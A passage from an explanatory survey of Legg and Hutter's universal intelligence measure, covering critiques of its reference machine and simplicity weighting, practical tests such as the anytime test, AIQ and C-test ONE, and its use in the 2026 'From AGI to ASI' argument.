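Leike and Hutter therefore call the measure "entirely subjective", an unusually direct concession given that Hutter helped create both AIXI and the measure.

Prediction does not have this problem. A predictor sees the next symbol whether or not its prediction was right, so a bad prior causes only a limited number of errors. An agent, however, sees only the results of the actions it takes. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, and a dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow a rule that gets only every third bit right, while random guessing would get half of them right.

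Legg and Hutter had expected the choice among *simple* reference machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. The 2015 results make the word "simple" hard to rely on, but they do not refute this expectation, because Leike and Hutter designed their machines to cause trouble and regard them as unnatural. One could require that the new machine and a standard one be able to imitate each other using short translating programs. That would exclude a machine with chess built in, but a machine that enforces "do nothing" might pass, because its rule is short enough to add only a few bits to the translating programs. Leike and Hutter add that someone would still have to choose the standard machine.

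Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a universal machine by weighting each one according to how easily the others can imitate it. He looked for weights that stay stable under this process and found that none exist. The problem was still open in 2026. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers only a partial answer, which is that a class of machines allowing arbitrary weights is unsuitable for induction.

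### Should simple environments count for more?

Even with an agreed reference machine, critics object to giving simple environments the most weight. Hibbard argued that Occam's razor applies to answers, such as the programs in Solomonoff's theory of prediction, where each program is a possible explanation of the data and shorter ones are better. The measure instead uses programs as questions that the tester puts to the agent. Longer programs are harder questions, so he thought they should arguably count for more. He kept this remark although the reviewers discouraged it.

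Legg and Hutter had already replied in the 2007 article. They point out that an environment that takes a long program to describe is not always difficult, since it may reward every action. They call a problem difficult only if even its simplest good solution is complex. They favour simple environments so that agents gain, on average, from preferring simple guesses. This justifies giving simple environments some weight, but it assumes that preferring simple guesses is a mark of intelligence, which is part of what Hibbard disputes.

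Hibbard conceded in the longer version of his paper that, with infinitely many environments, the weights must eventually approach zero as complexity grows. But a tester could give the same total weight to each level of complexity from 1 to 1,000 bits and reduce it only after that. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013), which extends the approach to groups of agents, also objects that the easiest problems receive the most weight. It instead weights problems equally within a finite set.

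Alexander (2019) makes a sharper version of the complaint in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*. He writes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet an agent's score depends almost completely on those at or below 100. The first claim is true, since only finitely many environments can have programs that short. The second depends on the reference machine, and he gives no calculation for it. Each environment above 100 bits has a tiny weight, but the number of environments can grow almost as fast as the weights shrink, so together they may matter. Leike and Hutter even describe a universal machine that has no programs of 100 bits or fewer. Hibbard's more cautious claim, that a finite number of environments determines all but an arbitrarily small part of the score, holds for every machine.

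Alexander proposes treating each environment as a voter that votes for whichever agent earns more reward in it. He decides the election with an ultrafilter, a mathematical device that specifies which sets of voters are large enough to win. With the kind he recommends, no finite set of environments, such as all those up to 100 bits, can affect the result. This removes the bias towards simple environments but creates a worse practical problem. Different ultrafilters can rank the same agents differently, and logicians have proved that nobody can exhibit a concrete ultrafilter of the kind he needs. Alexander himself describes Legg and Hutter's measure as more tractable.

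In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economists Dominitz and Manski welcome the idea of judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They argue that "simplicity" is vague and that people interpret it very differently. They also know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments or hypotheses are more likely to be true. In their view, science suggests that simple and complex things exist together, as when elementary particles combine to form planets and galaxies.

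Kolmogorov complexity resolves the objection about vagueness only once someone has fixed the reference machine. The other objection is harder to answer, because Legg and Hutter describe their weights as probabilities that make complex environments "less likely". In the June 2007 discussion, Legg argued that each complex environment must have a low probability because there are so many of them. That is correct for individual environments, but it does not show that simple ones are more likely as a group. The weights are easier to defend as a choice about what the measure should reward than as a claim about the world.

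Dominitz and Manski prefer to start from decision theory. Its first step is to rule out any option that is never better than some alternative and is sometimes worse. This step rules out no agents when applied across all computable environments, because Leike and Hutter proved that every agent is Pareto optimal there. Comparing agents by their worst results does not separate them either, since some environments give no reward whatever the agent does. Ranking agents across all these environments therefore requires a further criterion, and if that criterion is a weighted average, the weights must be chosen on grounds other than mathematics.

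## Tests built on the measure, and its use in 2026

To turn the measure into a test, researchers have to choose a reference machine, weights that a computer can calculate, how many environments to use and how long to spend in each, all of which the formula leaves open. Two groups did this in 2010 and 2011 and made very different choices.

### The anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, proposed an "anytime" test for any person, animal or machine, however fast or slow. An examiner could stop the test at any moment and have a rough score, and more time would make the score more reliable.

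They argued that a tester could not just draw environments according to the weights 2^(-K), because an environment with a one-bit program would come up half the time. They estimated that about 16 environments with a complexity of four bits or less would have some 95% of the weight. The share depends on the reference machine, but on any machine with such short programs the tester would keep drawing the same few trivial environments. Many of these would give the same reward whatever the agent did, so they could not separate a good agent from a bad one.

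Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore changed almost every part of the formula:

| | 2006 measure | Anytime test |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Length of the shortest program | Program length plus the logarithm of its slowest response time |
| Environments | All computable ones with a total reward of at most 1 | Only those in which the agent can always still affect its reward |
| Rewards | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1, with an average of 0 for a random agent |
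| Result in one environment | Total reward | Average reward |
| Choice of environments | All, with simple ones weighted more heavily | A sample whose difficulty adapts to the agent |

The new complexity is a variant of Levin's Kt that counts the time the environment takes for its slowest response instead of its total running time. A computer can calculate it if the tester limits the number of cycles, and it gives slow environments a low weight.

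The condition on environments rules out dead ends. Draughts fails it because a player can reach a position where every move loses. Draughts could pass if a slow defeat scored better than a quick one.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe changed the rewards because, when they are all positive, even a random agent's total grows as the test goes on. Averaging the rewards avoids this, but the average would be useless in the original environments, where the total reward cannot exceed 1 and the average therefore shrinks towards 0 for every agent.

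The test starts with the simplest environments and gives the agent one microsecond in the first. After each environment, the time allowed grows by half, and the complexity rises or falls in proportion to the average reward. An agent that averages 0.5 at complexity 8 moves up to 10, and one that averages −0.5 moves down to 6. After 35 increases, the agent has more than a second for the next environment, and the test has lasted about three seconds. The examiner therefore doesn't need to know in advance how fast or clever the agent is.

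An agent could try to cheat by acting at random until it was ahead and then stopping. To prevent this, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe ignore the most recent rewards of an agent that stays idle. If it acts ten times in the first half of its time and then stops, only its first five rewards count.

The final score is the plain average of the results from all the environments, easy or hard. This is a weakness, because the difficulty keeps rising for as long as the agent does well, but the level it reaches does not directly count towards the score. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe treat that level only as extra information, and they leave open whether the average would stay above zero if the test ran forever. The score does not estimate Legg and Hutter's Υ.

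### People against Q-learning

The first trials used a simplified version of the test that did not adapt to the agent. Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2011), in *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test*, built small worlds of connected cells. Two programmed characters, Good and Evil, move between cells by repeating a fixed sequence of actions. Good leaves positive rewards in the cells it visits, and Evil leaves negative ones. The agent collects whatever is in the cell it enters, so it does best by predicting where Good will go next.

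They tested Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table estimating how much reward each action will lead to in each situation. They compared it with a random agent, a "follower" that steps towards Good whenever Good is in a neighbouring cell, and an "oracle" that has access to Good's next move. After 10,000 steps in one eight-cell world, the random agent averaged 0, the follower nearly 0.5, Q-learning about 0.625 and the oracle about 0.83.

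They also ran the four agents in 300 worlds with 3, 6 or 9 cells. They estimated each world's complexity by compressing a description of it with the program gzip, a rough substitute for K. Q-learning's reward fell as complexity rose, while the other three agents' results barely changed. This is encouraging, since complexity should make a world harder for an agent that has to learn it.

In a separate trial, *Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) compared people with Q-learning. The 20 human participants were staff and PhD students from a university department, aged 20 to 50. Each person completed seven exercises, one in a world of each size from 3 to 9 cells, with 20 to 80 steps per exercise. The display used coloured squares and neutral symbols, and nobody told the players which character was Good. A Q-learning agent played the same 140 exercises.

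People averaged 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.506). With only 20 people, the result does not show that the two are equal, because the published statistics are compatible with anything from a lead of about 0.05 for people to a lead of about 0.09 for Q-learning.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that something was wrong with the test, because they did not consider Q-learning very intelligent. They had given Q-learning some advantages, such as choosing its settings from 400 combinations to suit this kind of world, but they thought the main problem might be the choice of environments. Weights that favour short descriptions make rich interaction very unlikely, so the test hardly measures social skills or the ability to build on earlier knowledge. *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, a later account by Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo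 and colleagues, adds that Good and Evil never reacted to the player and that nothing people learned in one exercise helped them in the next.

Shane Legg and Joel Veness read the result differently in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They suspected that the worlds had a simple random structure that suits algorithms better than people. They also objected that the worlds did not come from a universal machine, so the test differed greatly from the measure. If they are right, the trial is not evidence against Υ.

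Legg and Veness are right that the trial did not test the measure itself. However, the complaint about missing interaction also applies to tests closer to the measure, because a short random program is unlikely to contain another agent worth interacting with. The result is also not necessarily a failure, since Legg and Hutter had written in 2007 that a person might not score much higher than some learning algorithms. Anyone who accepts their definition could also accept the tie, at least for very simple worlds.

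### AIQ

Legg and Veness stayed closer to the original formula in their test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They used BF, a programming language by Urban Müller, as their reference machine. Its eight symbols move along a tape, raise or lower the number in a cell, read input, write output, and start or end a loop. They added a symbol that writes a random value, so that environments could involve chance.

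The test works as follows:

1. The tester draws symbols at random until an end marker comes up. Every extra symbol makes a particular program less likely, so short programs come up more often and nobody has to calculate K.
2. The tester removes pointless code, such as an instruction to add one followed by an instruction to subtract one, and discards programs that don't both read and write.
3. The program runs as an environment. In each cycle it can read the agent's actions, and it writes a reward, scaled to between −100 and +100, and an observation. If it needs more than 1,000 steps in any cycle, the tester discards it. About 90% of programs stay within the limit.
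4. The agent plays each program twice, once with the rewards as written and once with their signs reversed.
5. The agent's score is its average reward over all the programs.

With step 4, a random agent's expected score is zero, because its expected gain in one version of an environment equals its expected loss in the other. Rewards also cancel out in environments that give the same reward whatever the agent does.

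The sampling in step 1 saves a lot of computation because the tester doesn't have to calculate complexity. For the original C-test, calculating the complexity of one 15-symbol program required running more than two trillion programs. With sampling, the tester knows only the length of the program drawn, not the complexity of the environment, which a shorter program might also produce. Every program that produces an environment adds to that environment's weight, whereas Legg and Hutter count only the shortest. AIQ also uses fixed-length episodes in which all rewards count equally, because a tester cannot check whether a program's total reward would stay below 1 forever.

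Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent. In episodes of 100,000 cycles, their order from lowest to highest was:

- Random, which chooses its actions at random;
- Freq, which tracks the average reward for each action and ignores observations;
- Q(0), the simplest form of Q-learning;
- Q(λ), a more general form of Q-learning;
- HLQ(λ), a version by Hutter and Legg that adjusts its own learning rate;
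- MC-AIXI, an approximation to AIXI that learns to predict its environment and plans by simulating possible futures.

They used 10,000 programs for each agent except MC-AIXI, which needed too much computing time for that many. In shorter episodes, all the learning agents scored lower. The others kept their order, but MC-AIXI lost its lead because its complex model takes a long time to learn. The winner therefore depends on the length of the episodes. The 2006 measure handles this choice through the weights of environments that give rewards early or late, but a practical test needs a fixed number of cycles.

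Legg and Veness also varied how much MC-AIXI could plan and remember. More planning consistently raised its score. A longer memory seemed to stop helping beyond a depth of eight, though the margins of error were too wide to be sure.

The lengths of the programs partly address Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's worry about trivial environments. In a sample of 200,000 usable programs, almost 40% had ten symbols or fewer, but a substantial share had 20 or more. Legg and Veness found programs of fewer than five symbols uninteresting and could not understand many of those with about 30. A long program can still produce a simple environment, so these figures do not measure how complex the environments were.

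To check whether the results depended on details of the machine, Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols on the tape from 5 to 2, 10 and 20. They also lengthened the observations, swapped the order of reward and observation, and raised the limit on computing steps. The results were qualitatively the same each time.

This shows that the ranking didn't depend on one setting, but not that it would hold in another language, because every variant was still BF. Legg and Veness point out that a machine resembling Lisp, a language built around lists, would favour environments that lists describe compactly, while one resembling Prolog would favour those based on logical rules. They call their result "one data point", and find some hope in BF being the first and only machine they tried. Hibbard's proof that a contrived machine can favour almost any environment still holds. AIQ makes it more plausible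 that a natural machine gives a sensible ranking, though "sensible" here means only that the ranking matches the order Legg and Veness expected.

### The measure in *From AGI to ASI*

In 2026 Legg and Hutter were using the measure to support an argument about the future of AI. *From AGI to ASI*, which they wrote with twelve Google DeepMind colleagues, came out in June 2026, and the group has revised it since. Genewein and colleagues call the measure the "Legg-Hutter score" and use it to place three kinds of system on one line:

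- **Artificial general intelligence (AGI)** performs about as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks.
- **Artificial superintelligence (ASI)** outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do. As an illustration, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010.
- **AIXI** has the highest possible score and marks the end of the line.

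They argue that because the score is continuous, nobody needs to define exactly where AGI ends and superintelligence begins. It is enough that the gap between them is large.

Genewein and colleagues say that their use of the score is "not literal", and their argument does not depend on anyone calculating it. But this limits how much the score can support the argument. They define AGI and superintelligence by human performance, not by a score. A system could beat every group of experts at the tasks people care about and still gain little on the full measure, if those tasks have little weight among all computable environments. The formula orders systems along a line and gives that line an upper end, but it does not show where present or future systems lie on it or that progress along it will be smooth. Genewein and colleagues expect real systems to have uneven abilities.

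AIXI is a learning algorithm that starts with no experience, whereas a language model, such as those behind chatbots, has already learned from a vast amount of text. A fair comparison would set AIXI against the model's architecture and training method, and count the reward each collects over its whole lifetime, including the time it spends learning. A model that is already trained should be compared with a version of AIXI that has seen the same training data.

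Even then, a large trained model might beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks. As the set of tasks grows towards all computable ones, AIXI must eventually have the higher average score. As with the original proof, this holds only if the measure and AIXI weight the tasks in the same way.

Genewein and colleagues' most important concession is that one may object to that average on the grounds that performance across all computable worlds is not the relevant standard for AI that has to be useful in ours. One solution would be to include only tasks of "current and future human interest", but a strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI. A less strict solution is to keep every environment but choose a reference machine that gives more weight to relevant ones. They note that theorists often treat this choice as irrelevant, but that it may matter in practice.

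Their suggested remedy is to collect as much data as possible from interesting sources and train an approximate universal predictor on it. The data would then largely fill the role of the reference machine. In 2011 Legg and Veness had considered a similar idea, a reference machine that resembled the real world so closely that each challenge would come up as often as it does in reality. They chose BF instead, partly because such a machine would be far harder to build.

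### Doubts about a single scale

Changing the weights does not help if results from different environments cannot be added together. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, distinguish two views that often go unstated. Realists believe intelligence is one capacity, measurable in any system. Pluralists believe it consists of many capacities that depend on their context and cannot be reduced to a single measure. Oldenburg and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter's formula as an example of realism, because weighting environments assumes that one can compare them and combine the results.

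One of their examples is the desert ant, which finds its way home by tracking the distance and direction it has travelled. This works well in a featureless desert but would fail badly in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. A realist can reply that ants and people use different methods to solve the same problem, planning a route under uncertainty. A pluralist would say that this shared problem exists only in the mind of the observer who describes it.

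The ant is consistent with the formula, which would give it a high value in one environment and a low value in the other. Adding these values is a problem because half the possible reward in one environment may be a greater achievement than half in another, even though Legg and Hutter limit the total reward in every environment to 1. The more uneven a system's abilities are, the more its rank depends on how the tester combines its scores.

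Pluralism has drawbacks too. Oldenburg and colleagues point out that if every strategy that works in its own setting counts as intelligent, then nearly every surviving species is intelligent, and calling a species intelligent explains nothing. A pluralist can still compare two systems on a specific task, but can't claim that one is more intelligent overall, which is the kind of claim Legg and Hutter designed their measure to support.

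### A C-test for language models

In October 2026 Hernández-Orallo returned to the C-test. *Artificiality's First Exam* replaces the test's original reference machine, a minimal computer, with a language model, and the machine's programs with instructions in ordinary English. He wanted to produce problems that are too hard for the best current systems but whose difficulty and answers the examiner already knows.

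In the new test, C-test ONE, the person or system has to continue a series, as in 1998. One example is Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro, where the rule is "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". The difficulty of a series is the smallest number of bits for any hint that lets a small language model continue it correctly. That number combines how improbable the model finds the hint after seeing the series with how many tokens (pieces of text) it processes in reaching the answer. A hint with a probability of 1 in 1,024 adds 10 bits, and processing 1,024 tokens adds another 10. If the model needs no hint, only the tokens count.

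A larger model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, generates the rules and runs each one several times to check that its results are consistent. It then searches for rival rules that fit the visible terms but continue differently. If a rival is about as simple as the intended rule, the test shows more terms until the rival no longer fits. Finally, a small reference model has to produce the right continuation with the help of a hint. This step certifies the problem and sets its difficulty.

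Of the 151 initial problems, 107 gave consistent results. Hernández-Orallo tried three reference models and gave the problems to twelve language models, which had to supply the next five terms correctly. The table also shows the difficulty at which the fitted success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the twelve, falls below one in three.

| Reference model | Problems with no close rival | Certified problems | Hardest certified problem | GPT-5.6 Sol falls below one in three at |
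|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 71 | 51 | 380 bits | 190 bits |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 80 | 38 | 187 bits | 178 bits |
| Qwen3-8B | 76 | 32 | 190 bits | 283 bits |

With Qwen3-14B, harder problems had lower success rates (a correlation of −0.79). The models' scores also agreed fairly well with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (a correlation of +0.76 across the ten models that appear in both). A small model can therefore help set problems that a much stronger one fails to solve, although few problems fell between 190 and 380 bits.

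The choice of reference machine still matters a great deal. With Qwen3-8B, GPT-5.6 Sol should start to fail only beyond the hardest certified problem, so the test cannot locate that point. The difficulties are also upper limits, because the search may have missed a hint that would give a lower value. Including the running time, which distinguishes Kt from K, added almost nothing, since the hint's description length alone gave a correlation of −0.78.

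Hernández-Orallo's approach depends on human culture by design, much as Legg suggested doing with Wikipedia in 2007. This makes the problems meaningful to people, but the material is in English and mostly reflects Western culture.

Legg and Hutter's objection to the C-test still applies, since the model never has to act. As a next step, Hernández-Orallo proposes small games. Their difficulty would depend on the complexity of the solution, whereas in Legg and Hutter's measure it depends on the complexity of the game.
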